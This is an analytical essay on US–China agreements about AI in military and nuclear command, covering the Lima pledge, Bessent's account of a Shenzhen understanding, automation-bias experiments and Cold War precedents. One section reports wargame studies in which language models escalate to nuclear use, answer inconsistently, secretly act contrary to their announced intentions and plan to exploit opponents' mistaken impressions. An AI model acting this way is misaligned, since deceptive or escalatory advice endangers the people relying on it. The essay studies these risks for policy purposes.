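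The American vote against the resolution was consistent with the Lima statement. The resolution was about AI throughout nuclear command and control, which is roughly what people wrongly believe the Lima statement covers. A government can promise that its president will make the final decision on nuclear use and still oppose General Assembly discussion of the software in its warning centers. China's abstention is harder to interpret. China may have wanted to avoid opposing a popular resolution without accepting its contents.

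The summits on responsible military AI are a little more revealing, because governments can endorse the closing documents without taking on any legal obligation. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the Seoul document the following year, but its earlier endorsement implies that it did not object to the forum itself. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, fewer than half of the governments present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

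| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Made the pledge | Made the pledge |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Voted against | Appears to have abstained |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The American position moved more than the Chinese one over this period. The Biden administration took part in everything up to Lima, and the Trump administration stayed out of both later texts. China accepted the general call to action at The Hague and the single nuclear sentence at Lima, and nothing else on the list. By early 2026, both governments may have been unwilling to make promises about military AI in a large group. That would fit with both preferring to deal with each other directly, as they did in Shenzhen, but two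 refusals are weak evidence.

### The Shenzhen understanding

The agreement that Bessent described after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is about military decisions in general. He gave his account to the television channel CNBC the next day, using "SI", short for "super intelligence". The fullest version is in Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times. Bessent described the agreement in three ways within a few minutes:

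- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers any military decision, however small. The second and third cover only major decisions, and the third applies only to the launch of an operation. Suppose an officer sends out a hundred drones, which then pick their own targets for the next six hours. The third version permits this because the officer was involved in the launch. The first would require a human to be involved each time a drone chose a target. Whether the second permits it depends on whether the attack counts as "major".

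The distinction matters in practice for the American armed forces. Frudd reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The Pentagon's standing directive on autonomous weapons already requires designs that let commanders and operators use appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. So if Bessent meant one of the narrower versions, the United States may have promised only what it was already doing.

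The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of weapons than the Lima sentence, but it is the weaker promise on nuclear weapons because it requires less human control. Using a nuclear weapon is clearly a major military action, so all three of Bessent's versions would cover it. But a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Under automatic retaliation, an officer who only confirmed that the sensors were working would be involved but could not stop the launch. Bessent's first version even has the AI making the military decisions, with humans taking some part.

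Trump's own remarks do not clarify the agreement. "So, President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," he told reporters at the White House, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). KJZZ noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump described something the two leaders were going to do, whereas Bessent described something they had already agreed. Both may have been right, if Trump and Xi accepted a principle and left the rules for later. Bessent may also have presented a friendly exchange as a firmer agreement than it was.

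The Chinese account does not settle this. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This statement does not mention military decisions. It is also Xi's own proposal, and Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted it. By contrast, Xinhua does report that the two sides agreed on the plan for "strategic stability" between them. Trump mentions super intelligence in the same report, but only as an area for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

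After Xi's state visit in September, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It came out almost two months before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, so it cannot record what they agreed there. Shortly after that meeting, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the United States had yet to publish its own account of the talks. The White House had not answered Frudd's request for comment when his article came out, but it posted Bessent's words on one of its social media accounts, Rapid Response 47, on the day of the interview.

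The post shows that the White House was happy with what Bessent said, but it does not show what Xi agreed to. The Straits Times, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* and Frudd all relied on the same interview, so they add no separate confirmation. As late as 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's (2026) article *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

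On the public record, the military clause comes from one American official, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not include it. Bessent was in a good position to know what happened, since he attended the meeting in Shenzhen and Mint describes him as the lead American official on relations with China. But he is a Treasury secretary, and he was speaking on television about the armed forces of two countries. A fuller American record may still appear, but an official Chinese text with the same clause would be more valuable, because American diplomats could quote it. They have had such a text for the nuclear sentence since November 2024.

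## The case for starting with nuclear AI: a shared interest in avoiding accidental war

The best argument for beginning with nuclear weapons does not require the two governments to trust each other. Neither wants to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has a selfish reason to keep faulty software away from the decision. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Both states would lose from an accidental nuclear war.
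2. AI can make such a war more likely.
3. Holding back on AI in nuclear systems would cost neither state an advantage it wants.
4. Governments own these systems, so they can bind themselves without asking any company.

If all four hold, an agreement should be useful and fairly easy to reach. The first is almost certainly true. The main problem is a tension between the second and the third, because the uses of AI most likely to contribute to an accident are also uses that both militaries want.

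### Why both would lose

Neither country would be likely to gain from an accidental nuclear war, since the side that launched by mistake would still face retaliation. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) trace arms control to this kind of shared interest. They cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1961 that even enemies can both gain from avoiding certain outcomes.

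A state can fear an accidental nuclear war and still want its rival to worry about one. A leader's threat to fight a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be national suicide. It becomes more believable if the leader might lose control of events. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. The United States and China therefore share a strong interest in avoiding accidental war, but a weaker one in avoiding all risk of it.

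### From a false warning to a launch

A leader who believes a false warning could start an accidental nuclear war by retaliating against an attack that never happened. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could take less than fifteen minutes. Officers need part of that time to detect the launch, check it and brief the leader, who may then have only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

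False alarms have nearly led to accidental nuclear war at least twice. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado and at other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. The Air Force sent up fighters, missile crews went on higher alert, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

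On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. In a World Economic Forum (2018) article that recalls the incident, Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote a paper on AI and nuclear war for RAND, an American research organization, warned that "things that are relatively simple can raise tensions".

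Neither alarm involved AI, but both show problems that an AI warning system would face. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train such a system largely on simulated ones, and the 1979 alarm came from a simulation that looked real. In 1983 the sensors picked up a pattern of light that their designers had not allowed for, and machine learning is often least reliable on inputs unlike its training data. Still, a good classifier might have recognized the sunlight and spared Petrov the decision.

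A warning crew also needs time to check whether an alert is real, and that time may be shrinking. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Russian hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons have left less time to check an alert and consult than at any point since the Cold War. Hypersonic gliders fly lower than ballistic missiles, so ground radars detect them later, even when they are no faster over long distances.

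A short warning time matters only if a leader is prepared to launch before the enemy's warheads land. A leader who trusts submarines or hidden missiles to survive can wait to see whether anything explodes. The United States keeps the option of launching early. China long planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, but the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building early-warning satellites and moving toward launching on warning. If so, China is taking on the risk of launching over a false warning, which it used to avoid, and its interest in an agreement about such warnings should be growing.

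### Whether people would overrule the machine

Petrov disbelieved his computer. The fear is that an officer with a more impressive one would defer to it out of automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for automation bias in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wing and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then got advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether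 the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after getting advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

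These rates measure how easily AI sways people, not how often it misleads them, because changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often people are misled. It repeats the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time. Those percentages are based on all such rounds, including ones in which the AI was right. The estimates rise to about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group when only rounds with wrong advice are counted and the results are adjusted for age, sex, practice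 scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would suggest that excessive distrust is the bigger problem. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in 44% of rounds, so there should be about 519 easier rounds with AI advice in total. The analysis includes 516, or nearly all of them.

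The cadets' result suggests that training may help, but it is less clear that it would help in a missile-warning center. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets also saw many pictures in quick succession, while a warning crew may go a whole career without a serious alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Officers are therefore likely to stop questioning a warning system that has been right for twenty years.

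Accidents have happened both when people relied on automated systems and when they rejected them. Horowitz and Kahn recount that in 2003, faults in the Patriot air-defense system's automated tracking and identification, and a habit of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

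Adding more people does not necessarily help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three officers would wrongly accept a false alarm 10% of the time. If they judge it separately, from different evidence, all three will accept one false alarm in a thousand. If all three see the same AI assessment and tend to believe it, the rate could be close to one in ten, because the AI has become a single point of failure. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats this risk as one of three main factors that decide how dangerous a use of AI is, along with the role of humans and whether AI favors attack or defense.

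### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also affect a nuclear decision after the warning by recommending a response. Researchers have tested this by asking language models to lead imaginary countries through a crisis.

An early example is the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz summarize. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, led invented nations, while another model worked out the consequences of each move. All five escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful moves were more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. These models are now several generations old.

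Payne, of King's College London, used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose choice it had changed.

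In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and in 76% at least one reached threats of strategic strikes. The first figure may overstate actual nuclear use because Payne appears to count every action from the tactical level upward, including a strategic threat and a final warning, neither of which involves an explosion. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

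All-out nuclear war happened three times in the study. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, the accident rule raised a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum, and in one of those the model had chosen only a final warning. This is the closest the study came to an accidental nuclear war. The models were also ready to exploit accidents, and a government that did the same would be a poor partner for a hotline. After one of its own accidents, Gemini planned to use the opponent's false impression that Gemini was prone to risk.

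GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when a game had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of those with a time limit. The deadline meant that a side that was behind at, say, turn 15 would lose. It did not require the model to think any faster, so the result is not evidence about how a president would act with ten minutes to decide. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' storylines.

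The newest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to point in a different direction. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI gave eight American and Chinese models 151 expert-written scenarios, in many variations. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, a nuclear threat, or a nuclear attack. Every model chose a nuclear attack in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the two together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

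Much of the difference from Payne's results comes from what the researchers counted. Payne counted games that included nuclear use, and each game had about 31 choices by the two sides together. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time, and the choices were independent, about 47% of such games would include it at least once. The rest of the difference is probably due to Payne's set-up, in which each side faced an opponent who was also escalating, and every game had a winner.

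The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone thinking of using them as advisers. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. That figure was 42% for the Chinese model DeepSeek and 13% even for Google's Gemini, the most consistent model. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%).

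### What a game can show about a command post

These simulations show that a language model can give inconsistent or aggressive advice in a crisis. They cannot be used to estimate the probability that AI will cause a nuclear war, because that depends on which systems a state uses, what information those systems receive, who reads the output and what those people do with it. None of the simulations included a human leader who could ignore a recommendation.

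Even the evidence comparing models with people is limited. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, though they mention a US–China wargame without nuclear options in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Jensen and colleagues also asked all their questions in English, but Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. An American test in English may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would advise a Chinese officer.

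Simulations are good at showing that a tool should not be used. If a military wanted a model to draft options for a nuclear commander, and the model switched between recommending a threat and recommending restraint when asked the same question twice, that would be a good reason to keep it out. Passing such a test would prove much less because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, a model with its own instructions, documents and software may behave differently from the bare version they tested.

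AI outside the nuclear forces could also contribute to an accidental war. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find targets. With it, twenty people in an Army corps did work that took more than two thousand in a similar cell during the 2003 Iraq war, and American commanders reportedly used it extensively against Iran in 2026. In a war with China, a system like this might recommend striking a missile base that houses both conventional and nuclear weapons. An American commander could then attack part of China's nuclear force without meaning to. CNAS calls this problem entanglement, and a pledge about nuclear decisions does not prevent it.

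The second premise therefore holds if it means only that AI *can* raise the risk. The experiments do not show that AI would raise the risk overall, since better sensors and faster analysis might also give leaders more time to think.

### The AI that both militaries want

States would give up almost nothing by agreeing that no machine may order a nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, India and Pakistan, that have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch.

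Restraint earlier in the process would be harder to secure, because the Pentagon wants to use AI there. Its 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, has three stages: "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly in the second, where it would sort and analyze incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. As Fujimoto and Benz note, one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same plan. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, also supported using AI to help people decide faster and better, with a human still making the decision.

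The plan is not yet a working system, and in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the Pentagon set up a framework to guide investment in the wider command project and measure its progress. But the United States is clearly moving toward using AI in warning and planning, and it would be giving up something it values if it agreed to keep AI out of them.

China probably would too, although the public evidence is thinner. CNAS describes China as enlarging and modernizing its nuclear arsenal while bringing AI into its military. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. China is building early-warning satellites and will want software that can tell a missile from a cloud. It may want such software more than the United States does,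 because its crews have less experience with false alarms.

A complete ban may not be a good idea either, because if AI reduces false alarms, keeping it out of nuclear systems makes an accident more likely. CNAS recommends investing in AI for cyber and space defense, partly to give an enemy less reason to attack those systems. It also wants Washington to develop criteria for when and how people should stay involved in every nuclear-related process.

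Some rules might reduce the danger without taking away much that either military wants. Each country could promise that no AI assessment would raise an alert unless people had confirmed it with a second, independent kind of sensor. The United States already checks satellite data against radar, so it would mostly have to keep doing this as the software improves. The two countries could also promise not to tamper with each other's warning systems. Both promises address how a false warning could lead to a launch, which the Lima wording does not.

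Cooperation on nuclear AI is difficult because it would require discussing the systems involved. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both governments as opaque about AI's role in nuclear command and blames competition, which leads them to put advantage ahead of stability. Secrecy also has a security purpose, since an enemy who learned how a warning system weighs its sensors could look for ways to blind or fool it. China has a particular reason to say little because it has the smaller arsenal and relies more on hiding it.

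Checking a promise would be harder still. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can show an inspector from outside whether software has replaced an analyst. A pledge about the final decision avoids this problem because nobody has to describe a system to make it. The pledge was possible largely for that reason, but it also achieves so little because of it.

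### A promise not to do what nobody planned

Critics can therefore say that the human-control pledge forbids only what neither government intended to do. As far as outsiders can tell, this was true in 2024, and Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did not claim otherwise.

The reply is that intentions change. Several things could tempt a future leader to automate the last step:

- Faster or stealthier missiles might leave too little time for a person to decide.
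- A leader might fear that a first strike would kill everyone with authority to retaliate. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in response to this fear.
- A government might want the extra credibility that an automated threat could bring.
- Either state might suspect that the other had already automated.

Countries can more easily agree to rule something out before any of them needs it. In the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither was eager to do. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. The treaty had not removed the temptation, but it still gave other governments a rule to hold Russia to.

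The Lima statement is much weaker than that treaty and would do less, but it could still help officials inside each government. An officer who opposed a proposal for automatic retaliation could point out that the president had promised the opposite. A leader who wanted to go ahead would have to break a public promise to a rival or keep the program secret, which might not be very hard. A sentence in a readout would probably not stop a leader who expected an attack within days.

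The pledge also addresses the less likely way of losing human control, which is a deliberate decision to give it up. A state is more likely to lose control gradually, by trusting its software a little more each year and cutting the staff who check it, until the leader approves whatever appears on the screen. That could happen without anyone proposing to break the pledge. So the reply to the critics succeeds, but it justifies only a modest direct benefit. In the earlier worked example, it raises *d* for nuclear AI somewhat but doesn't change the carry-over, *c*.

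### Who owns the systems

The fourth premise is mostly true, and it describes the clearest practical advantage of starting with nuclear AI. Governments own the warheads, the satellites and the command posts. If Xi and an American president agreed that an officer must confirm every warning, they could order it without getting companies' consent or persuading a legislature to regulate an industry. Rules for frontier AI would usually require companies' consent, legislation or both.

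Companies are nevertheless getting closer to military command. Fujimoto and Benz report that defense contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military tools on frontier models, and that private firms are working on the Pentagon's joint command project. In July 2026, Jason Pruet of OpenAI sat on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems, according to a caption in Kimball's article. These links make it less safe to assume that military nuclear AI will remain a separate, government-built technology, though they don't show that a frontier model is part of any nuclear command system.

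A government doesn't need a developer's permission to refuse to buy a model, so it can still promise to limit its own use of AI. But it may not be able to find out alone whether a model it has bought is safe to rely on. Jensen and colleagues could not explain why the eight models they tested gave such different answers, because the developers do not disclose how they trained them. A defense ministry can demand more information than outside researchers can, but it would still depend on the company to tell it what changed between versions. A government needs that information to promise that its warning software is reliable, but not to promise who will give the launch order.

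## Whether Cold War hotlines and naval agreements led to arms control

If the Lima statement does only modest good by itself, the case for starting with nuclear weapons depends on what the statement might lead to. Optimists often cite the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and banned nuclear tests above ground that August. In 1972 their navies signed a safety agreement one day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles.

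The United States and the Soviet Union were already negotiating about weapons when they set up hotlines and signed the naval agreement, and the naval agreement later continued for years while arms control stalled. So although arms control followed these smaller steps, they may not have led to it.

### What each measure changed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about half a day to receive, decode and translate one long letter from Khrushchev. In a memorandum of 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline so they could send messages faster. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, and ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side typed in its own language, which gave translators an exact text and leaders time to think before they answered.

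In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and an American carrier launched planes to help it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the planes were going. Soviet ships nearby could otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized launches. Each also promised to tell the other immediately about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or about unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each would also announce missile tests in advance if the missiles would fly beyond its territory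 toward the other country.

This is the closest Cold War precedent for a rule about false warnings. Its weakness is that each side decided for itself which events were dangerous enough to report. Brezhnev seems to have learned from the press about the American false alarm of November 1979, and complained to Jimmy Carter in a private message.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 25 May 1972 dealt with a more everyday danger. American and Soviet ships had been bumping one another, and ships and aircraft had been making threatening movements, as FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, recounts. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, signed rules for captains and pilots:

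- Ships stay well clear of each other and do not disrupt the other side's formations.
- A ship that is following the other fleet to watch it keeps far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots do not make mock attacks on ships or perform stunts over them.
- Ships use agreed signals to show what they are about to do, and to warn that submarines are exercising underwater nearby.

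*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists the rule on formations among the main commitments. The rule was especially useful to aircraft carriers. A carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind while it launches planes, so a single ship cutting across its bow could stop the operation. The agreement sets no minimum distance. The Soviets had wanted one, but the Americans preferred to rely on captains' judgment.

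When a captain broke the rules, the other navy could complain through a naval attaché, without involving the foreign ministries. Officers from both navies also met once a year to review the incidents. They could admit mistakes more easily there than in public. An admiral who knew he would have to answer for his captains at these meetings also had a reason to control them.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the agreement has no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on leaving them out. American submarines were quieter and often followed Soviet ones, including some that carried nuclear missiles, so the United States had more to lose from restrictions. The two navies thus agreed on rules for encounters in which neither had much of an advantage to protect, and left out the ones that mattered most to the nuclear balance.

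In June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which committed both countries to consult urgently if a nuclear conflict seemed possible. In 1972 the Soviets had given Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a first draft in which the two countries would renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger thought this would undermine NATO, which relied on American nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces. He and a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, spent more than a year turning the draft into what Kissinger later called a "somewhat banal" statement that peace was the objective.

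He doubted it had been worth the effort. Four months after the signing, during another Arab–Israeli war, Brezhnev threatened to act alone in the Middle East, and the United States put its forces on higher alert around the world before replying.

The last measure was a pair of nuclear risk reduction centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow, which the two governments agreed to in September 1987 and opened in 1988. Their staff exchanged routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, over a dedicated link. This let officials send information that was important but did not justify interrupting a president.

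### Fewer incidents at sea

By the most commonly quoted figures, naval incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones cited these figures, which come from US Navy officials, in a 1985 article on the agreement. They cannot show how much of the roughly 60% drop the agreement caused.

Only one of the two navies, American and Soviet, supplied the incident figures. Its officers had to decide what counted as an incident, and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement gave them reasons to change how they decided. Officers might have reported more incidents because a report could now lead to a formal complaint, but commanders who wanted a quiet annual meeting between the navies might have reported fewer. The two figures are also more than a decade apart, so we can't tell from them whether the drop began in 1972.

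The number of chances for an incident also changed. Naval historian David Winkler attributes the incidents to the Soviet naval buildup after the Cuban crisis, American involvement in Vietnam, and the resulting closeness of the two fleets, the U.S. Naval Institute reports. His history of the agreement draws on State Department files, declassified Navy papers and interviews with participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis.

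American combat in Vietnam ended in 1973. If that alone halved the number of encounters, incidents would have fallen from a hundred to fifty without any agreement, and the rules would explain only the further drop to forty. But the Soviet navy was also growing and sailing farther from home. If encounters doubled instead, there would have been two hundred incidents without the rules, and the rules would have prevented 80% of them. Nobody can choose between these estimates without a count of encounters.

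The navies' behavior is better evidence that the agreement was useful, since they would probably have let it lapse if they got nothing out of it. They kept holding the yearly reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Winkler (2022) recalls in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that American and Russian delegations met at the Naval Observatory in Washington in 2012 to mark the fortieth anniversary.

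### What the dates allow

| Small step | Date signed | Arms agreement linked with it | Date signed | Talks on it began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 20 June 1963 | Partial test ban | 5 August 1963 | 1958 |
| Nuclear accidents agreement | 30 September 1971 | SALT I | 26 May 1972 | 1969 |
| Incidents at Sea | 25 May 1972 | SALT I | 26 May 1972 | 1969 |
| Risk reduction centers | 15 September 1987 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 8 December 1987 | 1981 |

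The table leaves out the 1973 agreement because people rarely credit it with any later arms agreement. In the other four cases, negotiators had been working on the arms agreement for at least a year and a half before the two governments signed the smaller one. The smaller agreement could still have helped them finish, but there was little time for it to do so.

Kennedy and Khrushchev cannot have built the trust to agree a test ban by using the hotline, because it did not start working until 30 August 1963, more than three weeks after the test ban was signed. Kennedy had announced on 10 June that test ban talks would soon open in Moscow, and the hotline memorandum was signed ten days after that announcement.

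The accidents agreement came out of the larger SALT negotiations, where the delegations had set up a group to work on the subject.

The naval agreement had a separate origin. FAS reports that Washington proposed naval talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970. When the naval officers first met in October 1971, the SALT negotiators had been working for almost two years, and Nixon and the Soviet leadership had already announced the focus of the first SALT deal in May 1971. The officers' good working relationship may have improved the mood, but it came too late to explain why the missile talks began or what they covered.

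### Cause, common cause, or neither

One could still argue that small steps help in ways the signing dates don't show. The best evidence is the risk reduction centers. After the two countries signed the 1987 missile treaty, they used the centers to send each other the notices it required, so the small agreement made the larger one easier to carry out. Small steps may also have given officials useful experience. Warner, who signed the naval rules in 1972, later campaigned for the centers as a senator, alongside his colleague Sam Nunn. But his experience with one safety measure led to another safety measure, which is a smaller step than moving from a safety measure to missile cuts.

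A common cause explains the timing better than the idea that hotlines and naval agreements led to arms control. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev and gave them a reason to want both a hotline and a test ban. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, both governments wanted to limit the cost of the competition, and Nixon wanted a successful summit before an election.

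That summit also produced agreements on space, medical research and the environment, which the two sides signed a day or more before the naval agreement. The order of signing doesn't show that the naval agreement led to SALT I, because the medical research agreement also came before SALT I and nobody believes it had that effect. The naval talks followed the summit's political calendar too. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the first round took place in the week when both capitals announced Nixon's visit, and the second ended days before he left. The encyclopedia entry says the negotiations took only two sessions of nine days each because the naval staffs kept their discussions practical. Both explanations can be true, since officers may settle technical details quickly once their leaders want a result by a certain date.

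When relations got worse, arms control stalled even though the navies kept meeting, which suggests that the naval agreement had not been driving arms control. The Senate never approved SALT II, the treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979, and in November 1983 the Soviets walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. The naval reviews continued, apart from a delay in 1985 after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. Arms control recovered after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power that year, though the naval rules had not changed.

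The best reading is that politics determined when the agreements came, and that the naval agreement was worth having for its own sake. Some agreements may have helped bring about later ones, since the evidence covers only a handful of agreements between one pair of countries, and Winkler's sources are much better on the American side than on the Soviet side. But this history gives no good reason to expect the Lima statement to lead to much further cooperation.

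The Lima statement may not even have the practical value of the naval rules. It is more like the 1973 agreement, because it states a principle but gives officers nothing new to do. If the two governments wanted a nuclear AI agreement more like Incidents at Sea, they would have to write down what an officer should do after a doubtful warning and whom to tell, then meet every year to review the cases.

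### American calls to Beijing

The United States and China have made military safety agreements since 1998, and no limits on nuclear weapons have followed. In January of that year, their defense ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which UDN describes as the first confidence-building mechanism between the two armed forces. It provides for a yearly meeting of senior officers and for working groups. Unlike the Incidents at Sea agreement, it gave captains no rules to follow when they met another ship.

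On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing with authority. I-Media, a Taiwanese outlet, says the crisis lasted longer because the two governments had no quick way to communicate, and that Washington then pushed hard for a notification system.

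The US and Chinese defense ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link. But each side has to request a call, and the other can refuse or ignore the request. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that when Washington had tried to use hotlines to China, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room.

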